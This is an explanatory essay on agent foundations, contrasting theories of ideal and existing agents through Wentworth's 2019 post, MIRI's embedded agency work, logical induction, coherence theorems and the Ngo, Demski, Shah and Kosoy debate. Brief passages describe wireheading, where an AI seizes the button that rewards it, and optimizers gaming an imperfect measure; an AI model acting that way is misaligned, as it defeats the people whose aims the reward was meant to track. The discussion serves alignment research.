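# Should agent foundations theorize ideal agents or existing agents?

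## What is the question, and who asked it?

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, choose and change. An agent in this sense is anything that behaves as if it had beliefs and goals. People are the clearest example. Bacteria, financial markets and neural networks (computer programs that learn from data) fit the definition to some degree, and rocks don't fit at all. Interest in the subject comes largely from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because many researchers expect advanced AI systems to be agents.

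A theory of agency could describe ideal agents, which are defined by the strong properties they should have, whether or not anything like them exists. It could also describe existing agents, the real systems that already behave to some degree as if they had beliefs and goals. In September 2019, the researcher John Wentworth published a short post called *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment research. The post asked which kind of theory people in AI safety want. Wentworth mostly wanted a theory of existing agents. Most theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) seemed to have ideal agents in mind, and Wentworth suspected that this difference explained many disagreements with one of them, Abram Demski.

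### MIRI and the agent inside its world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, a nonprofit, in 2000. They first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that more intelligent systems would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI dated its focus on agent foundations from 2013 and a shift to engineering-heavy research from 2017. So theory was no longer the institute's main priority when Wentworth wrote, although Demski and a colleague, Scott Garrabrant, were still working on it.

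The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) attributed the decision to the speed of AI progress and said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, said more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. Demski had by then been out of a job for over a month.

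The team had worked on a fault in the standard model of a rational agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces that model through a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

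The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At each step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program, run on a universal computer $U$, that might be generating everything the agent sees. The last sum is over all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from the present step to the last step, $m$. The alternating sums and maxima on the left mean that AIXI averages over what the environment might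 send back and picks the best action at every step, including future ones.

Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate. These are the only environments it considers, and none of them can contain AIXI, because no computer could run it.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller to mark where she ends and the world begins. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Because she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, she can alter herself, and her parts can go wrong.

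An idealized theory can be useful, as the frictionless plane is in physics, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that a theory need not describe anything one could run. But they argue that Emmy faces problems of a different kind, which a slower or rougher AIXI would not solve. AIXI learns in the Bayesian way, starting with a huge collection of possible worlds and discarding those that clash with the evidence. Emmy cannot fit even one fully correct world into her collection, so many of the usual guarantees fail, and her beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

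Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into four problem areas, which they warn overlap. Decision theory is about how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is itself a fact about the world. For example, an agent that already knows it will take the ten-dollar bill on the table still has to make sense of what would happen if it took the five. Embedded world-models is about how an agent can represent a world that contains the agent and is too large to fit inside it. A map of an unfinished road, for example, cannot be right if the builders read it and then deliberately build the road differently.

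Robust delegation is about making a more intelligent successor, or becoming one, without losing the original goals. The successor is like an adult who sincerely wants to help a toddler, but finds that the toddler seems to want almost anything, depending on how the adult asks. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. For example, an agent that builds houses might set up a sub-agent that cares only about stairs.

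### Two uses for a theory of agency

Wentworth starts with two reasons people in AI safety might want a theory of agency. The first is to design AI agents. If AI systems are going to be agents, their builders need to know how to make an agent that performs well in the widest possible range of environments and can reason about and modify itself while keeping its goals. The second is to describe humans as agents. An AI that is to serve people has to treat them as agents with wants of their own, so researchers need a theory of how things made of atoms can want anything or model the world, and of how to reliably recover those wants and models from physical observation.

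A designer needs only one design that works, and so tries to prove that some design has the properties on the list. Those properties should be as strong as possible, even if most existing agents lack them. Someone describing existing agents wants to know what every system with certain properties must be like. Such a theory should cover as many kinds of agent as possible, so the properties can be weak, provided that real systems have them. Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing power. Wentworth considers it a major step for design, but it does little to describe cats or bacteria, which probably have nothing like it inside them.

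Wentworth's distinction concerns what a researcher is trying to do, not which of these theories is true. Two people could accept all the same theorems and still disagree about which problem to work on next, or about whether a given theorem was progress.

### How the problems divide

Wentworth then says which aim each open problem mainly serves. He considers logical counterfactuals and Löbian reasoning more relevant to design.

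A logical counterfactual answers the question "what would happen if I did B?" for an agent that can prove it will do A. Doing B is then logically impossible, so the probability of a good outcome given B is undefined. The ordinary rule for conditional probability divides the probability of B and the good outcome together by the probability of B, which here is zero over zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the five pays more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an if-statement with a false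 condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So the agent, given enough time to search, finds the proof and takes the five.

Löbian reasoning is an agent's reasoning about what it, or a system like it, can prove, within the limits set by Löb's theorem. It matters most for delegation. An agent handing over to a successor with the same rules of proof would like to assume that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this about every statement could also prove every statement, including false ones. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. If an agent gives up the demand for proof and trusts its future self for no reason,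 it may put a task off forever, always expecting to do it later.

Wentworth also treats all robust delegation problems as problems of agent design. This makes sense for most existing agents. Bacteria do not search for proofs about their own behaviour, and people choose a ten-dollar bill over a five without difficulty.

Detecting agents in an environment leans towards description, because the task is to find which parts of a physical system are agents and work out what they believe and want. The question of whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure also leans that way. That structure might be a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will reach the goal. A gigantic table with a response for every situation could produce the same behaviour without any of these parts, and a digger wasp can look purposeful while merely repeating one response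 to one stimulus. If the right sort of behaviour did guarantee the structure, an observer who saw a system act well could conclude that there was a goal inside to look for. A designer who wrote the goal in by hand has less need of the answer, since they already know the goal is there.

Most of the problems of embedded world-models apply equally to both aims, as does the lack of a Cartesian boundary. Named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances, a Cartesian boundary is a clean line between the agent and everything else, like the one Alexei's screen and controller provide. A bacterium has no such boundary, and an AI that could alter the hardware it runs on wouldn't have one either.

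The division is less clean than this suggests. Demski and Garrabrant count value learning as part of robust delegation, and value learning means working out the goals of a less intelligent agent despite its inconsistencies. Wentworth wants a theory of existing agents for a very similar purpose. Demski and Garrabrant also treat human beings as evidence, because people manage to take the ten dollars, so human decision-making must involve something that the formal models lack. Wentworth's sorting leaves out subsystem alignment, which belongs partly on each side. It matters to anyone building an AI out of parts, but Demski and Garrabrant's real-life example is evolution, which favours reproduction yet has produced animals that want many other things. Wentworth allowed for a huge amount of overlap and claimed only a difference of emphasis.

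Matt MacDermott also uses this distinction in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, calling the two kinds of work normative and descriptive. MacDermott considers them increasingly separate, with different ideas of how they would help alignment, and takes *Embedded Agency* as typical of normative work, which is essentially a search for an embedded version of AIXI, and Wentworth's later writing as typical of descriptive work.

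### Which matters more

Wentworth thought that the best outcomes with AI would require both theories. Description seemed more directly relevant to human values, because reliably pointing an AI at what people want requires an account of how a physical thing can coherently want something in a world it cannot fully model. Design seemed to matter more for "scaling up" an AI that already had the right aims. Such an AI might copy and modify itself, and would have to do so without value drift, a gradual change in its goals, or wireheading. An AI wireheads when it seizes the source of its reward. For example, if its programmers press a button whenever it does well, it could get more reward by taking over the button than by doing well. On this view, even a perfect theory of design would not settle which goals the AI should preserve. Wentworth went on working from the description side, and GreaterWrong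 (2019), a mirror of LessWrong, lists a further post from 8 October, *Characterizing Real-World Agents as a Research Meta-Strategy*.

At the end of the September post, Wentworth asked researchers on the design side whether this was a fair account of their thinking and whether they found the distinction useful. A commenter on the description side replied that the problems were even more different than Wentworth had suggested. In this commenter's view, describing human agents requires both a model that fits humans and a model of the entire world in terms of the environment humans perceive, at a level of detail that suits the context.

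This difficulty affects anyone who hopes to infer human values from physical facts. People care about their homes and friends, which a list of atoms doesn't include. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which is also why people can keep their values when physicists revise their account of matter. A model of a person at the level of atoms or nerve cells might predict the person's movements very well without providing a usable account of what the person wants.

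## What would each kind of theory have to prove?

A designer needs an existence result. If $d$ is a design and $Q$ is the set of desired properties, it has the form

$$\exists d\; Q(d)$$

or "there is a design that has $Q$". Someone describing existing agents needs a characterization result. If $s$ is a system and $F$ is the form it must have, this is

$$\forall s\; \big(Q(s) \rightarrow F(s)\big)$$

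or "every system that has $Q$ also has $F$".

Neither result implies the other. A locksmith who builds a lock that nobody can pick has shown that such locks exist, but other unpickable locks might work completely differently. A proof that every unpickable lock has at least seven pins could be correct even if nobody could ever build one, and it would give the locksmith only one hint about how to build it.

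### Some agent or every agent

Issa Rice drew a similar contrast in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020). HRAD is highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for its programme on decision theory and related problems. Rice took from Demski a distinction between building agents from the ground up and predicting roughly what rational agents will do, but warned that Demski might have meant something slightly different. Builders need a theory that lets them understand and predict some advanced AI system of their choice, whereas predictors need one that works for every such system, including those whose inner workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim call prediction the more ambitious goal in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022).

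In a comment on Rice's post, Wentworth claimed to be working mainly towards the theory of every agent and thought the problem could be solved directly. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, thought this too ambitious and cited Rice's theorem, proved by the logician Henry Gordon Rice. It shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Kosoy concluded that a theory would need at least some constraints on how the agent is designed.

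Wentworth later explained "prediction" more modestly, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote. Statistical mechanics adds nothing logically to the quantum mechanics of single particles, but without statistical mechanics physicists could predict very little about a gas. Wentworth wanted a theory of agents to be predictive in roughly this sense.

In a 2023 comment under *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, MacDermott rejected the idea that one goal is just a stronger version of the other. MacDermott pointed out that building a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules of chess.

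I think MacDermott is right about the research, although Rice's logic is sound. Rice asks for the same kind of understanding in both cases, so understanding every system must be harder than understanding one. In Wentworth's version, the thing to prove also changes, because a designer proves that a system has $Q$, while a describer assumes $Q$ and proves $F$. This partly weakens Kosoy's objection, since assuming $Q$ excludes most programs.

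### Logical induction

Logical induction, Wentworth's example of progress on design, is a full-scale existence result. Ordinary probability theory cannot handle uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every consequence of a statement as of the statement. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must already be just as sure of both.

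*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at the listed prices, which may change every day, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that depends on the day and the prices so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

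Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only \$4.50 by then. By day 100 it has paid \$50 for 100 shares worth \$100, and it gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it is a theorem that either X or Y is true, but neither X nor Y has a proof. If X costs 20 cents and Y costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost \$5 in total. At least one statement is true, so the shares are worth at least \$10.

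The main theorem is that for any such process of publishing theorems, there is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing such a sequence. A difficulty is that some statements are about the prices themselves, such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would leave no price at which the market could settle. They therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

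Logical inductors have other useful properties. Their prices converge, and in the limit every theorem has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0. They learn to give high probabilities to theorems that follow an efficiently computable pattern, often long before the proofs appear. If the digits of π are hard to predict, they learn to give about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit is a 7. They also learn to trust their own future beliefs, which matters to anyone designing an agent that must rely on its later self. The proofs show that if the prices lacked one of these properties, some efficient trader could exploit them.

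These further theorems hold for every logical inductor, so in form they are characterization results. But cats and bacteria are probably not logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not choose what to reason about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. A market could have absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor. Even if a cat's brain contained a logical inductor, a biologist could not use the theorems to work out what the cat believes on a given day.

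### Money pumps and markets

The best-known characterization results about agents are coherence theorems, which show that an agent that avoids certain losses must act as if it maximized expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average.

The simplest of these losses comes from a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay \$1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and pays \$1 to swap A for C, another \$1 to swap C for B, and another \$1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is \$3 poorer, and the other party can repeat the trades. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's than C's, and C's than A's.

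Wentworth tried to use the coherence theorems to describe an existing system, financial markets, and it didn't work. Many real systems should be hard to pump for money, and markets notoriously are, so the theorems seem to imply that they have beliefs and a utility function to look for. But the theorems assume that preferences don't depend on the path, and a market's preferences can. Wentworth explains this in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now exchange Apple for Google depends on how they got there. If the trades enriched people who especially like Apple, Apple shares will fetch more. Two markets with the same total holdings can therefore have different preferences, and economists have long known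 that such a market may have no "representative agent" whose utility function describes the whole.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth described such systems as groups of subagents, smaller agents inside a larger one. One example is a committee of two that accepts a swap only if both members gain.

| Outcome | Value to first member | Value to second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| A+ | 6 | 3 |
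| B | 2 | 5 |

The committee will swap A for A+, since both members gain. It will not swap A for B, because the first member would lose, or B for A, because the second would. It also refuses to swap A+ and B in either direction. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to assign equal values to A and B, and to B and A+, and therefore to A and A+, but the committee prefers A+. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor counts them as equal. Yet nobody can run a money pump on it, because every swap it accepts makes both members better off, so it can never return to an outcome it has left.

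Wentworth argued in 2019 that there was nothing inherently wrong with incomplete preferences. Four years later, he retracted this in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. Soares had persuaded him that a system with such preferences follows a dominated strategy, one that does worse than another available strategy.

Soares argued that intelligent members would bargain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers the committee will receive. If it lands heads, the first member would gain 10 and the second would lose 1. If it lands tails, these amounts are reversed. Under its rule, the committee would reject either offer. But before the toss, each member can expect to gain 4.5 if the committee accepts whichever offer comes, so both should agree to accept it. Such deals fix how much one member's gains count against the other's, which moves the committee towards a single utility function.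 If both members count equally, A and B are each worth 7 and A+ is worth 9, so the committee will now swap B for A+.

The argument assumes that the members can see these gains and keep their agreements. Wentworth pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't make side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but didn't think this was very relevant to alignment. Wentworth thought it was, because learning what humans value requires a theory that fits humans. So resistance to money pumps may be the better condition for a theory of existing agents, while a theory of ideal agents can also require that its agents never pass up a sure gain.

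### Starting from real systems

Wentworth turned the failure with markets into a research method, which he argued for in October 2019. A theorist picks a real system that behaves somewhat like an agent and checks whether the best current characterization of agents fits it. If it fits, the theorist has learned something about the system. If it doesn't, the theorist has found a gap in the theory and an example to help fix it. Wentworth thought these checks were important because people working on pure theory can manipulate symbols indefinitely without knowing which direction is progress.

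The corrected theory still has to be general. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, predicts human choices well. But there is no reason to expect everything that pursues goals effectively to choose the way humans do, so prospect theory does not characterize agents in general.

The bacterium *E. coli* is another of Wentworth's test cases. When someone drops a sugar cube into its water, the bacterium has to work out which way the sugar is increasing from very noisy measurements. The chemical state of its sensor molecules tracks whether the concentration has been rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming if the concentration has been rising, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it has been falling. Biologists readily describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are equations for changing chemical quantities.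 Wentworth told AXRP that nobody knows how to get from those equations to goals and beliefs.

Wentworth hoped part of the answer would come from selection theorems. These are results about what a system must be like if some process has selected it for doing well, as evolution selects organisms and training selects neural networks. Coherence theorems are an early example, since selection should favour systems that don't waste resources. Another selection theorem might explain why organisms are so consistently made up of separate modules. But researchers don't yet have a good definition of a module, and Wentworth expected a theorem with the wrong definition to need too many assumptions and yield too little.

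Filan asked whether a very powerful AI would be more like an ideal agent than like *E. coli*. Wentworth agreed that ideal agents matter as the limiting case that real agents approach, but argued that people find the right mathematics by starting from intuitions about real things. When a real agent doesn't match the theory of ideal agents, as happened with markets, the theory probably needs correcting.

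A related objection is that bacteria and markets lack abilities that matter most in advanced AI, especially reflection (reasoning about oneself) and planned self-modification. Wentworth accepted that a theory based only on existing agents would probably be incomplete, but replied that physicists needed Newton's theory of gravity before they could find Einstein's. Einstein's theory gives nearly the same answers as Newton's when speeds are low and gravity is weak, and a later theory of agents should likewise agree with the earlier one in simple cases. The committee theory already reduces to utility maximization when a system has no internal state. This is a good reason to begin with simple agents, but it doesn't show that studying them will explain reflection.

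One commenter doubted that a bacterium has definite wants or beliefs to discover. On this view, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, people attribute wants and beliefs to a bacterium because it is a convenient way to think about something complicated. Several such descriptions might be useful for different purposes, with no fact about which is correct. The same problem arises for people. We can predict a person fairly well by treating them as an agent, but we can also treat the person and their phone together as one agent, and the two descriptions may imply different wants.

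Wentworth replied that some levels of description are natural and do not depend on the observer. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe how fluids flow using only averages, such as the density and momentum in each small region, and ignore individual molecules. These averages are enough to predict one another, because the averages in one region depend on those in neighbouring regions and on general properties of the fluid. If physicists also tried to track how lopsided the spread of molecular speeds was, they might need still more statistics to predict it. If they dropped the density in some regions, their predictions for the other regions would fail.

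Wentworth expected "a human with wants" to be a natural level of this kind, with few competing levels nearby. Physicists know that the fluid equations work, but nobody had comparable equations for people, so this part of the reply was a conjecture.

### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a characterization result aimed at capable AI agents. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

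They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and does not choose at random. They also require the agent to be competent. When given a goal of up to $n$ steps, possibly with alternatives, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

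The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 35% of the time, and a researcher wants to learn this number from the agent. The researcher gives it the goal "either turn left and then see the door open at most $k$ times in 20 presses, or turn right and then see it open more than $k$ times". The agent's first turn shows which result it is betting on. A perfect agent turns right when $k$ is 6 and left when $k$ is 7, so the researcher can estimate the probability at about seven in twenty. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

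$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, goals of 101 steps give an error of at most about 0.075, and goals of 10,001 steps reduce that bound to about 0.0075. For a rare event with $P = 0.001$, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the probability, so a competent agent may know very little about such events.

Richens and colleagues contrast this with the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Beliefs that an observer fits to behaviour this way need not be true, and one could even assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. The new theorem does not assume that the agent is rational, and the model it recovers has to match the real environment. This partly answers the worry that an agent's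 beliefs exist only in the observer's description. But Richens and colleagues don't claim to recover the model as the agent represents it, or to show that the agent uses it to plan.

They also prove that the result fails for myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action, because even a perfect myopic agent need not have learned the probabilities. They then trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. That error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

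Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, if $\delta$ is below one half. For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. Strangely, the extension to hidden states applies even in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals are about the real states, not what the agent observes. After its first choice, the agent can succeed by moving at random and may never know that it has succeeded. If the goals were about observations instead, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

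The theorem is still far from covering Wentworth's examples, since nobody can give a bacterium a goal with 101 steps. It also recovers only half of what Wentworth wanted, because the researcher chooses the agent's goals and learns only what it must know about the world. Someone trying to understand a person has to discover the goals as well.

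## Can a theory of ideal agents help with the AI systems people build?

Today's most advanced AI systems are trained by machine learning instead of following rules that a designer wrote. Most of MIRI's theorems are about agents that nobody has trained, and some are about agents that no computer could run. Critics therefore doubted that this work would make real AI safer. The longest public argument about it began with the question of what kind of thing intelligence is.

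### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, compared intelligence with momentum and with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation that calculates an organism's fitness from its traits. Thick white fur helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm it in a desert, so the equation would have to describe the whole animal and everything around it.

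Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, dates the phrase to September 2018. People who hold this view tend to expect that there is one ideal decision theory, and to think contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no obvious harm. Ngo doubted the view, partly because human and animal brains are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copies of them anyone has made.

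In everyday life, people predict one another fairly well by assuming that everyone has consistent beliefs and goals. Ngo asked how well this assumption would work for an agent much smarter than any human. It might work well except in extreme cases, as Newton's physics does when used in place of Einstein's. Or it might mislead theorists, as a caveman would be misled if he used his intuitions about thrown rocks to reason about outer space.

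Demski replied that rationality is probably closer to fitness, but that this matters much less than Ngo supposed. Biologists consider fitness very important even though their models of it are rough. Demski compared MIRI to someone who sees the similarities between animals and wants to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics to biologists who say they don't need such a theory.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used a different comparison to argue that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, rather than starting with what makes animals evolutionarily fit. Shah agreed that the mathematics of natural selection and genetics had been very influential, but credited its precise predictions. As far as Shah could see, rough ideas about the fitness of particular animals had not helped anyone build anything.

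Daniel Filan suggested the counterexample of doctors who understand evolution and can therefore see why overusing antibiotics will make the drugs less effective. Shah found this a little convincing. People would have discovered the problem anyway, but later and after more deaths, so a rough theory can help when people have to get something right the first time. If AI suddenly became much more capable, researchers would have little chance to learn from mistakes, and MIRI's approach would look better, but Shah still wasn't persuaded that it was the right one.

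### The limit of perfect rationality

In 2020, Ngo restated the objection using an analogy to electricity. People can learn how electricity functions by measuring voltage, current and resistance, without knowing that current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Knowing the nature of electricity helps them understand cases that the measurements don't explain. Ngo had thought MIRI was trying to find out how intelligence functions, but now accepted that it wanted to know the nature of intelligence first.

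But Ngo thought MIRI was wrong to focus on what happens as intelligence increases without limit. Fitness is a good concept, but "perfect fitness" may not be, and it is hard to see how anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining animals that live forever or have infinitely many children. The same may be true of perfect rationality. Ngo concluded that the best way to find a theory of intelligence is to study how it works in the systems that have it.

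Demski partly agreed, and had recently been working on agents that are only partly agent-like. But Demski rejected the idea that logical induction is about perfect rationality, saying that it is about reasoning with limited computing power and describes how a reasoner improves over time. Embedded agency, in Demski's view, is also largely about an agent's limits. According to Demski, agent foundations researchers inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and have been trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. Logical induction still needs massive computing power, Demski said, because theorists start from the ideal and try to "drag it down to Earth".

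Ngo thought this approach wouldn't achieve much if its starting point was incoherent. If AIXI isn't useful to study, then AIXItl, a version that limits computing time and program length, probably isn't either. Demski also thought AIXItl was the wrong way to make the ideal practical, but defended the starting point. Gamblers and statisticians have used probabilities and expected values for centuries without reasoning perfectly.

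The success of probability theory is good evidence that an ideal can help people who fall short of it. For example, a statistician can work out the odds of a bet without having a probability for every statement about the world. This success is weaker evidence that an ideal can help with trained systems, because a statistician chooses to use the theory, while a neural network may have learned some other way of getting good results.

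Demski also thought that Ngo had confused building an agent with predicting one. Demski expected that people would eventually understand rationality precisely enough to build an agent even out of pasta and rubber bands. But a theory for predicting agents has to be much more approximate, because nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn from a complicated problem.

Vanessa Kosoy argued that no theory can usually predict exactly what an agent will do. Someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play those moves and be just as good, so predicting them must take about as much skill or computing power as playing them. But a weaker player can still predict that the champion will win. Kosoy hoped that researchers could similarly prove safety properties of an AI without predicting its every action.

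### How far a rough theory can reach

Shah's main objection was about how people build complicated things. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code or logic gates underneath. Because each layer is reliable, engineers can build another on top of it, and eventually they have a search engine that nobody could explain in terms of logic gates alone.

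Shah thought an imprecise theory could support conclusions about things "one level above" it, as with evolution and antibiotics, but not about things two or more levels above. MIRI's theory would first have to change how researchers do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce safe advanced AI. Shah expected, with weak confidence, that the theory would remain too imprecise for that. Shah thought rough ideas about the safety of machine learning avoided this problem because they were already about machine learning systems.

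If a rough theory has an 80% chance of holding at each level, independently of the other levels, its chance of holding at three levels in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Filan accepted that more levels mean more ways to fail, but argued that engineers can plan for failure if a theory has error bars, meaning known limits on how wrong it might be. Some transistors in a computer can fail without stopping it, because the layers above allow for a certain number of faults. Economists can also model a market well even if individual traders are irrational, provided the traders' mistakes are uncorrelated.

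A commenter on Rice's 2020 post made a similar point about economics. Behavioural economists have more realistic models of people, but struggle to build models of whole markets from them because they can't measure how wrong the models of people are. Economists who assume people are perfectly rational know this is false, but they can at least begin to estimate how much error the assumption causes. On this view, a theory of ideal agents could be more useful than a more accurate description of existing ones.

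Shah agreed that error bars would help, but doubted that a theory of embedded agents would give any tight enough to use. Theories of why neural networks perform well on new data had not produced tight bounds for the main successes of deep learning. Filan's examples don't remove this doubt. Chip makers can measure how often transistors fail by testing thousands of them, but nobody in the discussion could say how far a trained system was from any ideal agent, or whether its departures from the ideal were uncorrelated.

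Demski suggested another way to be confident. Computer security experts, who rarely have an exact model of an attacker, look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. For example, if a sender encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, keeps the key secret and never reuses it, no attacker can break the encryption, however clever. If an argument needs three assumptions and each is 99% likely, the chance that all three hold is at least 97%.

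Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people build. A user can check whether a key is random and secret. With a trained system, it is hard even to state the right assumptions in terms of a theory of rationality, and harder to be confident in them. Demski's argument could therefore work for an AI built from the theory, but researchers would need a further argument to apply it to one produced by machine learning.

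### Cryptography, cars and birds

Kosoy thought that an abstract theory could guide engineers without giving them a design. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, can show that a problem takes exponential time. A programmer who knows this will look for solutions only to small or special cases, although the theory doesn't provide the best program. Cryptographers use the theory to work out what guarantees a protocol could have. Engineers then have to find a practical version of the protocol and make sure that the assumptions hold in the real system.

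Much of the theory of cryptography depends on unproven conjectures. It is still useful, because cryptographers can use it to show that many different protocols are safe if a few conjectures are true. Kosoy hoped that a theory of intelligence could do the same for AI safety, and pointed out that in the 1960s people might have called cryptography too messy for such a theory.

Ngo compared a theory of ideal agents to the abstract theory of evolution, which doesn't help anyone build a better bird. A similar theory of intelligence might show that agents do better with more computing power, or worse when other agents oppose them, which isn't very useful for safety. Kosoy replied that a car designer needs mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics, especially to prevent occasional explosions, which might be too rare to show up in any test the designer could afford.

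Kosoy also argued that the right level of theory depends on the danger. An aircraft designer worried about a fuel explosion needs chemistry, and one worried about lightning needs electromagnetism. Kosoy believed that the danger from AI comes from a very general fact about optimization. When a powerful system pursues an imperfect measure of what people want, it produces results that score well on the measure but aren't what people want. If so, researchers need a very general theory to deal with the danger. Kosoy agreed that they would also need to understand the technology and the messy humans whose goals it should serve.

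One of Kosoy's plans for applying the theory to trained systems is to prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned, then design a practical one that resembles it. Deep Q-learning is an example of a practical algorithm based on one with a mathematical guarantee. The original method, Q-learning, learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, and mathematicians have proved that it finds the best choices under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning adapts this idea by using a neural network to handle far more situations, though it had no known guarantee of this kind when Kosoy wrote in 2020.

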